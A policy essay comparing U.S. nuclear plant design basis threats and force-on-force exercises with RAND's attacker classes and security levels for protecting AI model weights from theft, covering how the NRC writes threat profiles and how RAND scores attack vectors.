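# Nuclear Design Basis Threats and Force-on-Force Exercises as a Model for Testing AI Developers' Security

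## What nuclear plants and AI developers are each trying to prevent

A design basis threat (DBT) describes the attackers that a nuclear site must, by law, be able to defeat. It specifies their number, skills and weapons, and may include help from an insider. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which regulates civilian nuclear plants, writes the DBT and keeps its details secret. Plants then undergo force-on-force exercises, in which a mock adversary force attacks the site to test whether its guards and barriers could stop a real attack.

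RAND, an American research organisation, has developed something like half of this arrangement for protecting advanced AI systems from theft. It sorts the possible thieves into five classes, from amateurs to the most capable states, and describes a level of security to match each class. But no regulator makes an AI company show that it meets any of the levels. Whether nuclear practice could fill that gap depends first on how alike the two problems are.

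### Sabotage and theft at nuclear sites

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) maintains two profiles because nuclear sites face two different dangers, radiological sabotage and theft. Radiological sabotage is a deliberate act against a plant that could endanger the public through radiation exposure. Theft means stealing what the agency calls strategic special nuclear material, which someone could use in a nuclear weapon, according to the NRC's *Threat Assessment* page.

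A saboteur could cause a radioactive release without blowing up the reactor, by disabling its cooling. Nuclear fuel stays hot after the chain reaction stops and can melt if it isn't cooled. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities*, from January 2014, lists three things that plant security protects: the controls on the chain reaction, the cooling systems, and the stores of spent fuel. A containment of steel-reinforced concrete surrounds the reactor, but the Fukushima disaster of March 2011 showed that no containment can block every release once the cooling has been out for several hours. Spent fuel is stored outside the containment, and if attackers drained a storage pool, the metal cladding around the fuel could overheat and catch fire. The National Academy of Sciences judged in 2005 that successful attacks on the pools were difficult but possible,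 though the NRC replied that some of the Academy's scenarios were unreasonable.

Nuclear power plants have to guard only against sabotage. The theft profile applies to fuel facilities that handle weapon-usable material. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the rule that set the current profiles in general terms, explains that spent fuel's size, heat and radioactivity largely protect it from theft. NRC staff reasoned similarly when Duke Energy wanted to test four fuel assemblies containing plutonium at its Catawba plant. The theft profile technically applied, but the staff approved exemptions from several of its requirements because each assembly was over 12 feet long and weighed about 1,500 pounds. The fuel was also less than six per cent plutonium, so a thief would have needed a great deal of it and an elaborate extraction process to make a weapon.

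### Why a copy of the weights is enough

Nothing comparable protects an AI model. A trained model consists mainly of a very long list of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these numbers until the model's outputs are good, and running the model means using them to do arithmetic on a user's request. The weights are stored as a file, so anyone with a copy, suitable software and enough computing power can run the model without the developer that trained it.

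Stealing a trained AI model is attractive because training is expensive and running the finished model is cheap. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Nevo, the director of the RAND centre that studies the problem, cited estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Gemini Ultra. Producing 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) with a finished model cost less than half a cent. These are 2024 prices, but a thief avoids the cost of training even if prices change. Some obstacles remain, such as working out the model's exact architecture, but Nevo considered them minor.

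Theft also removes most of the developer's safeguards. A developer that offers its model over the internet can monitor for misuse and train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but it can't monitor a stolen copy that someone else is running, and a little further training removes the refusals. A stolen model may also remain dangerous as it ages. Newer models reduce its value in a competition between countries, though Nevo thought a theft might still be worth years of progress. But someone who wants to use the model to do one terrible thing could still do it after a better model is released.

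Developers also fear tampering and other threats, but the RAND work began with theft because the weights combine the computing, data and know-how of training in one place. The theft of bomb material is therefore a closer nuclear parallel than sabotage. The comparison is a little awkward, though, because most of the nuclear experience is in preventing sabotage. Of the 23 force-on-force inspections that the Congressional Research Service counted for 2012, 22 took place at power plants and one at a fuel facility. The thefts also differ, since copying a file leaves the original in place, while stealing plutonium removes it from the vault.

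### Estimating the attack or prescribing the attacker

Engineers who have to decide how much protection against accidents is enough can use probabilistic risk assessment. They list the ways a system can fail, take the failure rate of each component from experience, and combine the rates along each chain of failures. Applied to attacks, the method would start from something like this:

risk = chance of an attack × chance that it succeeds × harm if it does

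The US Congress wanted to know whether such methods could help protect the country's nuclear weapons sites, where security costs had climbed steeply after the attacks of September 11, 2001. *Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems* (National Research Council, 2011) advised against using them to design security. It found no comprehensive analytical basis for defining the strategies of a "malicious, creative, and deliberate adversary" or assigning probabilities to them. It recommended, however, that the sites use some of the methods' tools to find weak points.

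Serious attacks are rare, so past frequencies rest on almost no data, and even the near misses are hard to interpret. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001*, al Qaeda considered striking a nuclear plant near New York in 2001 but dropped the idea partly because its operatives mistakenly believed that the airspace was protected. A table of past attacks would show zero for that plant, partly because of this mistake.

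Unlike pumps and valves, attackers also choose how to exploit a site's weaknesses. Suppose a site has three entry routes, where intruders would succeed 5, 10 and 40 per cent of the time. If intruders picked a route at random, about 18 per cent would succeed, and better security on any route would lower that figure. But an intruder who has studied the site would take the 40 per cent route every time, so securing the other two would not reduce that intruder's chance of success while the weakest route stayed the same.

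The SolarWinds hack, which began in 2019, is an example of this. Attackers whom analysts linked to Russian foreign intelligence hid a backdoor in a software company's updates, which 18,000 organisations installed. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the attackers then picked more than 200 of these organisations as targets, including the Pentagon and a cybersecurity firm, and went undetected for about 14 months. The number of ordinary break-ins those organisations had previously repelled would have been a poor guide to the danger they faced.

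Nevo did a small calculation in the same interview that shows, perhaps unintentionally, how fragile such estimates are. If 50 employees can read the weights and the chief executive is 98 per cent sure of each of them, the chance that nobody leaks is 0.98 to the power of 50, or a little over a third. At 99.9 per cent, the chance rises to about 95 per cent. This difference makes a probable leak improbable, yet nobody can measure loyalty that finely. The calculation also treats the 50 employees as independent, which they would not be if one recruiter were working on several of them. It is worth very little as an estimate of risk, though it is a good argument for giving fewer people access.

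The regulator doesn't have to calculate how likely an attack is if it instead describes an adversary that the site must be able to defeat. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission calls its adversary profile for sabotage a "reasonable hypothetical threat". Exercises at a plant can test whether it would defeat that adversary, and every comparable plant must be able to defeat the same one.

Officials still consider likelihood when they develop a profile of the attacker. In *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body that publishes nuclear security guidance, tells governments to characterise how likely various adversary actions are before they write a profile. The NRC did a good deal of statistical analysis to settle the number of attackers after 2001. So officials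 judge probability early, with access to intelligence, and then pass on a profile that omits the probabilities.

Even if a plant could certainly defeat the attacker described in its design basis threat, its operator would still not know how likely an attack was, or what would happen if a stronger force attacked. The IAEA expects governments to leave some of the threats they identify out of the design basis threat and to plan for those themselves, with the operator helping where it can. The United States divides this responsibility less clearly. In 2007 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission said that it expected guards who met a stronger force to keep fighting with "a graded reduction in effectiveness", and it refused to specify where the plant's responsibility ends and the government's begins. The American design basis threat also excludes attack by aircraft, the method used on September 11.

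A profile can also go out of date while everyone continues to meet it. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group and persistent critic of the NRC, argues that the agency's requirements had fallen behind the real threat before 2001. The National Research Council had a related complaint about the weapons sites and asked for a broader set of attack scenarios. These problems don't make the probability estimate a better choice, because it also has to start from a list of possible attacks.

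### Who bears the harm

A company free to choose the attacker it prepares for would probably choose a weak one. It will buy security until the next measure costs more than it saves the company, without counting losses that fall on other people. In an invented example, a theft of weights would cost the developer $1 billion and everyone else $20 billion, and a $50 million measure would lower the chance of theft by one percentage point. On average the measure would save the developer $10 million and society as a whole $210 million, so the developer would turn it down. Nobody knows the true percentage, for the reasons above, but whatever it is, the developer counts only its own share of the benefit.

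*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a RAND study of how American industries came to have compulsory security standards, found this reasoning behind the rules for nuclear reactors and chemical facilities. More than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of a chemical site that the rules were meant to cover, and an owner who saves money on guards does not bear the risk to those people. Competition adds to the problem among AI developers. Security slows development, so a company that suspects its rivals of skimping on it has a reason to skimp too. Former employees of leading developers have described this kind of lax attitude. A common standard helps partly because each company can trust that the others are also paying for security.

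Developers have strong reason to protect their model weights, which are among the most valuable things they own. The leading developers also have money and technical skill, and several have published security commitments. But self-interest justifies spending only up to what the weights are worth to the developer, and stopping a capable state may cost more than that.

The argument depends on whether outsiders would suffer most of the harm. Hardly anyone doubts this for a reactor. For AI, Mitch and colleagues concede that there is little precedent for a security lapse at a private company doing serious damage to society, and they expect policy to depend on how dangerous policymakers believe the models are. There is some reason for worry, since in 2025 the developer Anthropic said it could not rule out that its latest model might help someone develop biological weapons. However, strict rules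 could shut out small companies or give foreign competitors an advantage, and Mitch and colleagues had too little public data to determine which existing regime produces the best security.

Nuclear plants face pressure to economise even with a regulator. In June 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed looser rules on physical security, along with changes to drug testing and fuel storage. The agency estimated that the whole package would save a net $561 million to $1.01 billion over 30 years, nearly all of it for the industry, and said that protection would remain adequate. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) called the aim "simply to save reactor owners money".

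### The four parts of the nuclear method

The American system for making nuclear plants spend enough on security consists of a threat profile, a defence, a test and the legal power to enforce them. The NRC writes the profile, publishes an outline and restricts the details to people with clearance and a need to know. The licensee, the company licensed to run the site, builds the defence. Many of its obligations are performance-based requirements, which specify a result and let the company choose the means, but the NRC also requires specific measures such as physical barriers and a trained guard force.

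Force-on-force exercises test a plant's security. Mock attackers try to reach a target set, a minimum combination of equipment or actions whose loss would cause the harm the plant must prevent. The NRC has led these exercises itself, but Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026) reported in April that the commissioners had voted to have licensees run them by 2028. The NRC will observe and still choose the target.

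The other parts of this system depend on legal power. When the NRC strengthened the threat profile by order in April 2003, plants had to revise their security plans to match. In 2005 Congress made the exercises a legal requirement, with one at each power plant at least every three years. If an exercise exposes inadequate protection, the licensee must promptly add more.

The AI equivalents of these parts are unevenly developed. RAND's attacker classes can stand in for the profile, and its security levels describe a defence. A developer can also hire a red team, people with permission to attack its systems, but it chooses whether to do so and how to respond to the results. Mitch and colleagues sketch several ways in which a government or an industry body might make those decisions instead. The question is whether a government could enforce AI security levels as the DBT is enforced, by specifying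 the attacker, requiring each developer to build a defence against it, sending people to try to steal the weights, and acting on what they find.

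## How regulators write the attacker profile

The federal regulations contain a general version of the design basis threat. A protected version is more detailed and includes the number of attackers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the NRC wrote the April 2003 detailed version. GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) draws on successive drafts, the commissioners' voting records, and interviews with three of the four commissioners who took part.

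### From intelligence reports to a draft

Threat analysts at the NRC read reports and databases from the intelligence agencies, because the NRC doesn't gather intelligence itself. They find very few references to nuclear plants, so they mostly study what terrorists have done to other targets, usually abroad, and decide whether terrorists could do the same at an American plant. At the time of the audit, the analysts normally reported to the commissioners twice a year.

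In 1999 the staff began developing a screening procedure for "adversary characteristics", such as a particular weapon or tactic. They discard any characteristic that is already in the profile or that a foreign army would be more likely to use than a terrorist group. For each remaining characteristic, they consider who has used it, where, how often and against what target. They look at where it was used because they expect attackers in the United States to have more trouble with supplies and secrecy than attackers in a country with an insurgency. Some past targets, such as the Moscow theatre that Chechen rebels attacked in October 2002, also had much weaker security than a nuclear plant, so the staff take the type of target into account.

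The staff relied heavily on judgement to set the number of attackers. They chose a number within the size range of most known terrorist cells. They considered a larger force but decided that the authorities would be more likely to detect it before it struck. The September 11 attackers had worked in several teams, but the staff concluded that such teams would not necessarily converge on one plant. Intelligence and law enforcement officials told GAO that they had nothing to contradict this reasoning, but stressed how uncertain the size of an attack was.

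For the vehicle bomb, the staff looked at past bombings, including the one in Oklahoma City in 1995, which had the force of 4,800 pounds of TNT. They limited the weight that each attacker could carry because heavily loaded people move slowly. But even in their draft, the staff based the size of the boat bomb partly on the target, not only on terrorists' capabilities. They chose one big enough to do significant damage to a plant's water intake and reasoned that a bigger one would do little more damage.

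### Industry comments and the commissioners' vote

In January 2003 the NRC sent a draft to the plants' owners, other federal agencies and the governments of affected states. It also sent the draft to the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), which represents the nuclear industry. The NRC specifically asked the industry what a private security force could reasonably defend against and what the defences would cost. The staff then revised the draft, and the commissioners voted on it in April. GAO's account gives the fate of the main elements:

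| Element | NEI's objection | Staff's final recommendation | Commissioners' decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | None among its main objections | Within the range of most known terrorist cells | Accepted |
| Vehicle bomb | Improbably large, and some sites lacked the land to keep it at a distance | Reduced to the size NEI proposed | Accepted |
| Weapons | Some too expensive to defend against or typical of an enemy of the United States | Several removed | Two more removed |
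| Violent insider | No cost-effective defence | Kept | Kept, but staff vetting could reduce the likelihood |
| Weight carried by each attacker | None among its main objections | Limited by the need for speed | Reduced further |

The sums were large for the companies. NEI estimated that defending against one of the weapons would initially cost each site $1 million to $7 million, or as much as $455 million across all 65 sites, and then up to $2 million per site each year. It estimated that defending against the violent insider would cost each site $2 million to $8 million for equipment, plus $5 million a year for additional staff.

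The staff had good evidence for the two weapons that the commissioners removed. One had turned up in weapons caches in the United States, although nobody had used it in an attack there. The other was easy to obtain and appeared in captured terrorist training videos. The commissioners gave no reason for the removal in the memorandum recording their decision, but some explained their own votes. One considered the weapons typical of an enemy of the United States, and plants don't have to defend against such enemies. Another accepted that the threat had grown but wanted the staff to work out first whether private guards could reasonably be expected to cope. A third wanted to keep both weapons, and told GAO that he supported one of them because he thought defending against it was affordable.

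The industry can still make its case to the NRC in private. In October 2025 NEI sent the NRC a letter recommending changes to the design basis threat, and in February 2026 the two held a closed meeting to discuss it. *Summary of February 05, 2026, Closed Meeting with the Nuclear Energy Institute* (Simonian, 2026) lists 29 attendees, 13 from the NRC and 16 from NEI, power companies and other firms. The letter isn't public, so outsiders can't compare what the industry requested with what it eventually gets.

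### The threat or the budget

GAO called the NRC's process "generally logical and well defined" but criticized it because the same analysts interpreted the intelligence and listened to the industry's objections during the same few months. The analysts then made changes that the industry wanted, although the intelligence had not changed. This created at least the appearance that the profile depended on what the industry thought it could manage. Danielle Brian, director of the watchdog group Project on Government Oversight, went further in *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security*, describing the industry's influence as inappropriate.

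The NRC replied that the changes came from further analysis during several rounds of internal review. It had deliberately combined threat analysis and consultation to save time after September 11, and had since gone back to analysing the threat before consulting anyone. The evidence is inconclusive. The staff kept the violent insider and at least one weapon over the industry's objections, which is hard to explain if the industry was simply getting its way, but they also cut the vehicle bomb to exactly the size NEI had proposed.

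The NRC had never claimed that the profile described only the threat. When it announced the 2003 version, it described the profile as the "largest reasonable threat" that a private guard force should be expected to face under existing law, as quoted by the Congressional Research Service. GAO agreed that the commissioners were entitled to consider what was reasonable, but objected that they had no stated criteria for deciding. Nobody could tell whether a weapon was missing from the profile because terrorists were unlikely to have it, because only an army would use it, or because defending against it cost too much.

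Suppose intelligence points to ten attackers, but the regulator decides that private guards can only be expected to stop six. If the profile gives the number as six without explanation, later readers may take it for an estimate of the threat, and the government may not notice that it has to plan for the other four.

GAO recommended that a different office collect the industry's comments and that the commissioners adopt explicit criteria for their decisions. The NRC largely accepted the first recommendation. GAO later reported that the threat analysts would not be responsible for obtaining outside comments until they had given senior managers an initial assessment, and that another branch would evaluate the comments first. The NRC resisted the second recommendation, arguing that explicit criteria could unduly restrict the commissioners and that the voting record explained their decisions well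 enough. GAO had read the voting record and found that the commissioners had used different criteria.

In 2003, one commissioner had suggested a more open solution, which was to keep the larger vehicle bomb in the profile and exempt sites without enough land to defend against it. The profile would then have continued to describe the threat, and the exemptions would have shown which plants fell short. A regulator of AI developers could do the same by describing the thief it expects and keeping a separate record of which companies can't yet stop that thief. The record would be very useful to thieves, so it would have to be at least as secret as the profile.

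The Energy Department, which is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons sites, has its own design basis threat for sites where sabotage could release radiation. Comparing the two agencies' threats gives a rough check on the NRC's choices. According to GAO, the department used similar intelligence and also based its number of attackers on the size of terrorist cells, but its profile included several weapons and other capabilities that the NRC's did not. The NRC's staff had considered some of those weapons and then removed them. This suggests that the agencies disagreed more about what they were willing to require than about what terrorists could do. It doesn't show which was right, and the Energy Department was writing rules for government sites rather than private companies.

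### What the public rule contains

The general version of the profile is in section 73.1 of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope*. As the text stood in July 2026, the profile for sabotage begins with a "determined violent external assault", an attack by stealth, or deception, including diversions. The attackers might come as one group through a single entry point, as several groups through several entry points, as a mixture of groups and individuals, or as individuals at separate points. The plant has to prepare for all of these. The text then describes what the attackers bring:

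- **Training.** They are well trained, including in military skills, and willing to kill or be killed. They know enough to identify the equipment or locations that they need to attack.
- **Inside help.** A knowledgeable insider may assist passively, by providing information, or actively, by opening doors, disabling alarms or joining in the violence.
- **Weapons.** They have suitable weapons, including hand-held automatic weapons with silencers and accurate long-range fire.
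- **Equipment.** They carry incapacitating agents and explosives, which they can use to break in or to destroy parts of the plant or its security system.
- **Vehicles.** They may use land or water vehicles to bring themselves and their equipment close to the plant's vital areas.

The rule then lists four other dangers: an internal threat, a bomb in a land vehicle, a bomb in a boat, and a cyber attack. Either bomb may be coordinated with the assault. The internal threat is separate from the insider who helps a team of outsiders, so it presumably covers an employee who acts alone. The cyber attack would matter most to an AI developer, but the public text gives no details of it, not even the attackers' skills.

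The profile for theft matches the one for sabotage almost word for word, except that it doesn't mention vital areas when it describes the vehicles. But GAO reported that the NRC's profile for facilities with weapon-usable material is more stringent than the one for power plants, so the stricter parts must be mainly in the protected details, not the public text.

NRC officials gave GAO two reasons for preparing for stronger thieves than saboteurs. Stolen bomb material could do far more harm than sabotage at a power plant. A thief also has to get past the guards twice, on the way in and out, while a saboteur who is willing to die only has to get in. The Energy Department similarly reserves its most stringent profile for sites that store nuclear weapons or the material for them. For AI weights, the potential harm could still justify preparing for a stronger attacker. The second reason is weaker,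 because someone who copies a file over a network doesn't have to walk out with it.

Some sites are exempt from parts of the profile. Certain spent-fuel stores that come under a reactor operator's licence, for example, don't have to defend against the boat bomb. Guards have to stop the attackers from destroying or disabling vital equipment. In 2003 the commissioners supported a clarification that sites don't have to "defeat" the attackers in the ordinary sense, since that might require offensive tactics that private guards can't legally use.

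### What the NRC keeps secret

The public rule doesn't give the number of attackers, a full list of their weapons, a weight limit for what they carry, or the size of either bomb. The NRC puts such details in separate documents. For power reactors, these details are safeguards information, which is legally protected but not classified. Disclosing them can bring civil and criminal penalties, according to the NRC's July 2003 *Fact Sheet on Force-on-Force Exercises at Nuclear Power Plants*. GAO also described the detailed 2003 profile as safeguards information. Plants' security plans and exercise results contain protected information too.

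The Congressional Research Service calls the detailed documents "classified", but it seems to be using the word loosely for those about reactors. None of these accounts establishes whether the NRC classifies the details of the theft profile, though one might expect it to because bomb material is more dangerous.

The intelligence behind a profile can be more secret than the profile itself. The NRC closed its February 2026 meeting with the industry because the discussion involved safeguards information. The commissioners closed their own discussion of "Proposed Changes to the Design Basis Threat," scheduled for August 26, 2026, because they expected it to involve classified information (NRC, *Full Written Explanation*, 2026). Keeping the two separate is useful because a plant's security managers need to know how many attackers to prepare for, but not how an intelligence agency learned about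 them.

A few hints about the hidden figures are public. Besides the rough range for the number of attackers, GAO disclosed that the vehicle bomb is larger than most that terrorists have used. The Congressional Research Service reports critics' claims that the profile leaves out rocket-propelled grenades. Outsiders cannot judge from these hints whether the profile is adequate, and GAO observed that the secrecy had made it hard for the NRC to reassure people who doubted it.

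### How the profile has changed

The design basis threat has been part of the NRC's regulations since 1979. In the first big change, the NRC added a vehicle bomb to the profile in response to two 1993 events, the bombing of the World Trade Center in New York and an incident in which someone drove a vehicle into a nuclear power plant site.

After September 11, 2001, the agency acted by order, which was quicker than writing a new regulation. It imposed interim security measures in February 2002 and revised the attacker profile on April 29, 2003. The new profile had more attackers, a longer list of weapons and a larger vehicle bomb. Plants had a year to submit new security plans and another six months to put them into effect, so the deadline fell more than three years after the attacks. By NEI's count, the industry had spent over $1.2 billion on additional security by the time of the GAO report.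 The commissioners expected a period of "regulatory stability" in which plants could adjust.

Congress then intervened. The Energy Policy Act of 2005 told the NRC to revise the profile through a public rulemaking and to consider 12 factors. As the NRC lists them, they were:

- the events of September 11;
- an assessment of physical, cyber, biochemical and other terrorist threats;
- attacks by several coordinated teams with a large number of people;
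- help from several employees;
- suicide attacks;
- attacks by water and by air;
- large explosive devices and other modern weapons;
- attackers with sophisticated knowledge of how the facility operates;
- fires, especially long ones;
- attacks by several large teams on shipments of spent fuel;
- the adequacy of emergency planning around the site;
- the theft of nuclear material.

The act required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to consider these factors but left it to decide what to do about them. In November 2005 the NRC published a proposed rule for comment, largely to turn the 2003 orders into general requirements. The final rule took effect in April 2007. The public text now included attackers willing to die, several teams entering at different points, boats, cyber attacks, and a vehicle bomb coordinated with another assault. The public could comment on this general text, but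 by then plants had been working to the protected details for years.

Later attempts to revise the profile have mostly happened out of public view. In January 2009, according to news reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, the NRC staff proposed giving the attackers more capabilities. The proposal failed because the commissioners split two to two, with one seat vacant. The current review follows a May 2025 presidential order for the NRC to reduce "unnecessary burdens" in its security rules and respond to "credible risks". Besides the February meeting, the agency scheduled closed discussions of the sabotage profile for June and July 2026. *Closed Meeting with Industry to Discuss the Design Basis Threat* (NRC, 2026) lists the July discussion. The separate rule that the NRC proposed in June 2026 would keep the design basis threat as the standard but replace "high assurance" of protection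 with "reasonable assurance".

### Aircraft and drones

The most prominent omission from the profile is attack by aircraft. In 2003 the NRC's staff advised against including attackers who enter a plant by air, because they found that attackers had rarely used that tactic against fixed sites. The commissioners thought defending against an airborne attack was mainly the federal government's job. Congress put air-based threats on its list in 2005, but the 2007 rule still left them out. The NRC also rejected a petition to surround plants with barriers, known as "beamhenge", made of steel beams and cables.

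The NRC argued that the military and other federal bodies provide active protection against aircraft and that plants already had to limit the damage from a crash. In 2002 it had ordered them to prepare for large fires and explosions, whatever the cause. A 2009 regulation made this permanent, with requirements for fighting fires, keeping the reactor core and spent fuel cool, and reducing radioactive releases. Another rule that year required the designers of new reactors to assess the effects of a large commercial aircraft hitting the plant. They have to show that the core would stay cool or the containment would stay intact, and that the spent fuel would remain protected. Existing reactors didn't have to meet this standard.

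Opponents of the omission challenged the 2007 rule in court, but a federal appeals court upheld it in *Public Citizen v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2009).

There is a reasonable case for the NRC's position, since private guards can't shoot down an airliner. Even Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists wrote in September 2026 that there were "no practical protective measures" against hijacked jets used as missiles. But the 2009 rule for new reactors shows that an owner can limit the damage from an aircraft through the design of the building. A profile based on what guards can reasonably fight may therefore leave out attacks whose damage the company could reduce by other means.

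How much this matters depends partly on studies that outsiders can't check. The NRC's November 2024 *Backgrounder on Nuclear Security* says that research on aircraft attacks found a low likelihood of a radioactive release affecting public health, but the details are classified.

A small group could bring drones to a plant's fence, so it is harder to argue that stopping them is the air force's job. In 2019, after a two-year review, the NRC decided not to require plants to defend against drones. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Decision Leaves U.S. Nuclear Plants Vulnerable to Terrorist Drones* (2019) warned that the decision left plants unprepared for attacks aided by drones.

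A regulator can reasonably leave a threat out of the profile if the government plans for it instead, as the IAEA advises. The NRC, for example, has agreements with the aviation authority and the North American air defence command for early warning of airborne threats. But a plant does not have to prove that it can stop a threat left out of the profile. In the inspections that GAO described, mock attackers could use only the numbers, weapons and tactics in the design basis threat, except in a voluntary option for plants that had already done well.

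## Attacker classes and security levels for AI model weights

The NRC leaves some attacks out of its profile because it doesn't think private guards should have to stop them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the nearest thing AI developers have to a design basis threat, instead starts by listing the ways someone might steal a model's weights, including even a military takeover of the building. It then estimates what each of five classes of attacker could do, and uses the estimates to decide which defences belong in each of five security levels.

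Sella Nevo and five colleagues wrote the RAND report after interviewing 32 experts. Fourteen of these worked for leading AI companies, six were government specialists in information security, and most of the rest came from the security industry or had once worked for an AI company. The same people therefore advised on both the threat and the defences, which is roughly what GAO criticised in the NRC's 2003 revision. This matters less here because RAND can't make anyone pay for the defences and nobody gains much by understating the threat. That would change if a government wrote the attacker classes into law, and the government would probably want its intelligence agencies to redo the estimates first.

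### The 38 attack vectors

RAND calls each technique an attack vector. To get onto the list, a technique needed evidence that someone had used it successfully, or the word of several experts that secret cases existed. A few newer ones, mostly specific to AI, got in because most of the experts who commented thought them likely. The 38 vectors fall into nine groups:

- running unauthorised code on the developer's computers, usually through a software flaw (4 vectors);
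- compromising existing credentials, for example by tricking an employee into giving up a password (4);
- undermining the system that controls access, for example through a hidden backdoor (4);
- bypassing the main security system, for example by finding a second, less secure copy of the weights (3);
- attacks specific to AI, such as training an imitation on the model's answers (5);
- unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps or reading the signals that electronic equipment gives off (3);
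- physical access, from planting a small device to an armed break-in (7);
- attacks through suppliers of software, equipment or services (3);
- human intelligence, such as bribing or blackmailing staff or getting a spy hired (5).

Some of these attacks are cheap. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The breach of the password manager LastPass started with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, and a patch for that flaw had existed for more than two years.

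In a real operation, an attacker would choose several vectors and combine them. RAND therefore warns that strong defenses against one group of vectors don't make up for weak defenses against another. As with the site with three entry routes, overall security is about as good as the weakest point, so a developer with excellent software security is still vulnerable if an administrator takes bribes.

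### The five attacker classes

RAND's "operational capacity categories" (OC1 to OC5) grade operations rather than the organisations that run them. An intelligence agency might run an OC4 operation against one company and an OC5 operation against another that it cared about more.

| Class | People | Time | Budget | What they start with | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing | Hobbyist hackers |
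| OC2 | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure | Individual professional hackers |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure, or the insider's access | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers, such as intercepting communications | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
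| OC5 | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State powers and access developed over decades | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

The figures are rough ceilings. An operation with 300 people and $100 million exceeds the OC4 ceiling, so it counts as OC5, and a company that had prepared only for OC4 could not assume it would stop the attack. The budgets cover only the specific operation. A state can reuse tools it has already paid to develop, so an attack with a $10 million budget may exploit software flaws that cost far more to find.

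OC3 includes both crime syndicates and insiders, such as a senior researcher, who have much less money and hacking skill but already have access to sensitive systems. RAND put them in one class because defending against either costs about the same, even though the defences only partly overlap. In the NRC's profile, a team of attackers may have inside help, but RAND's definition of OC3 doesn't clearly include ten professional hackers who have recruited a senior researcher. RAND does list bribery as an attack vector, however, and gives OC3 a good score for it.

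The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful of OC5 operations. According to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?*, Nevo said a national AI project would need protection from OC5 only if it faced a highly capable rival with its own AI project, such as China.

### What each class could do

For every vector, experts estimated the chance that a single operation from each class would succeed. A score of 1 means a chance of up to 20 per cent, and each further point adds 20, so that 5 means more than 80 per cent. They assumed that the victim was an average technology company with only basic security, except where the attack was aimed at a particular defence, in which case they assumed that the company had it. Success meant getting closer to the weights, not necessarily leaving with them. These are some of the scores that RAND published:

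| Attack vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering (tricking people) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using a flaw unknown to the software's maker | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Digital access to a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Getting a spy hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
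| Reading signals that equipment gives off | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

OC5 gets the top score on 20 of the 38 vectors, OC3 on two, and the two weakest classes on none. Some vectors matter only to a company worried about states, because no class below OC4 scores above 1 on them. RAND counts eight of these, though its table seems to show nine. One is the armed break-in, which nuclear guards exist to stop.

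The scores are less precise than they look. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors, some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, and RAND describes the result as a "center of mass" of opinion. The experts agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking and the three weaker classes, but much less about spying, physical attacks and suppliers, and about OC4 and OC5 in general. RAND thinks the scores could easily be too low for states, because many of its national security interviewees said the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public. The analysis also mostly assumes a foreign state stealing in secret, and a developer would have a harder time protecting the weights from its own government.

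RAND then used the scores to assign each defence against a vector to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for that vector. In effect, this treats an attack with up to a 20 per cent chance of success as infeasible. The cutoff is reasonable for one attempt, but attackers can try again. If ten independent attempts each have a 10 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65 per cent. RAND acknowledges that the total risk rises with the number of attempts, but does not adjust the levels for this. The omission matters most for the weaker classes, since there are far more amateurs than billion-dollar operations.

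### The five security levels

Each security level (SL) has the same number as the attacker class it should stop, but the definitions claim slightly less at the higher levels. An SL3 system can "likely thwart" crime syndicates or insiders, and an SL4 system can likely thwart "most" standard operations by leading states. An SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to thwart most of those states' top-priority operations.

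For each level, RAND gives a benchmark, a cumulative list of the measures it estimates to be the minimum. SL1 is ordinary good practice: access controls, multi-factor login, up-to-date software and commercial security products. At SL2, the developer also keeps the weights only on servers, posts guards at its data centres and tracks every copy. Neither level is meant to stop insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest remaining risks at SL2.

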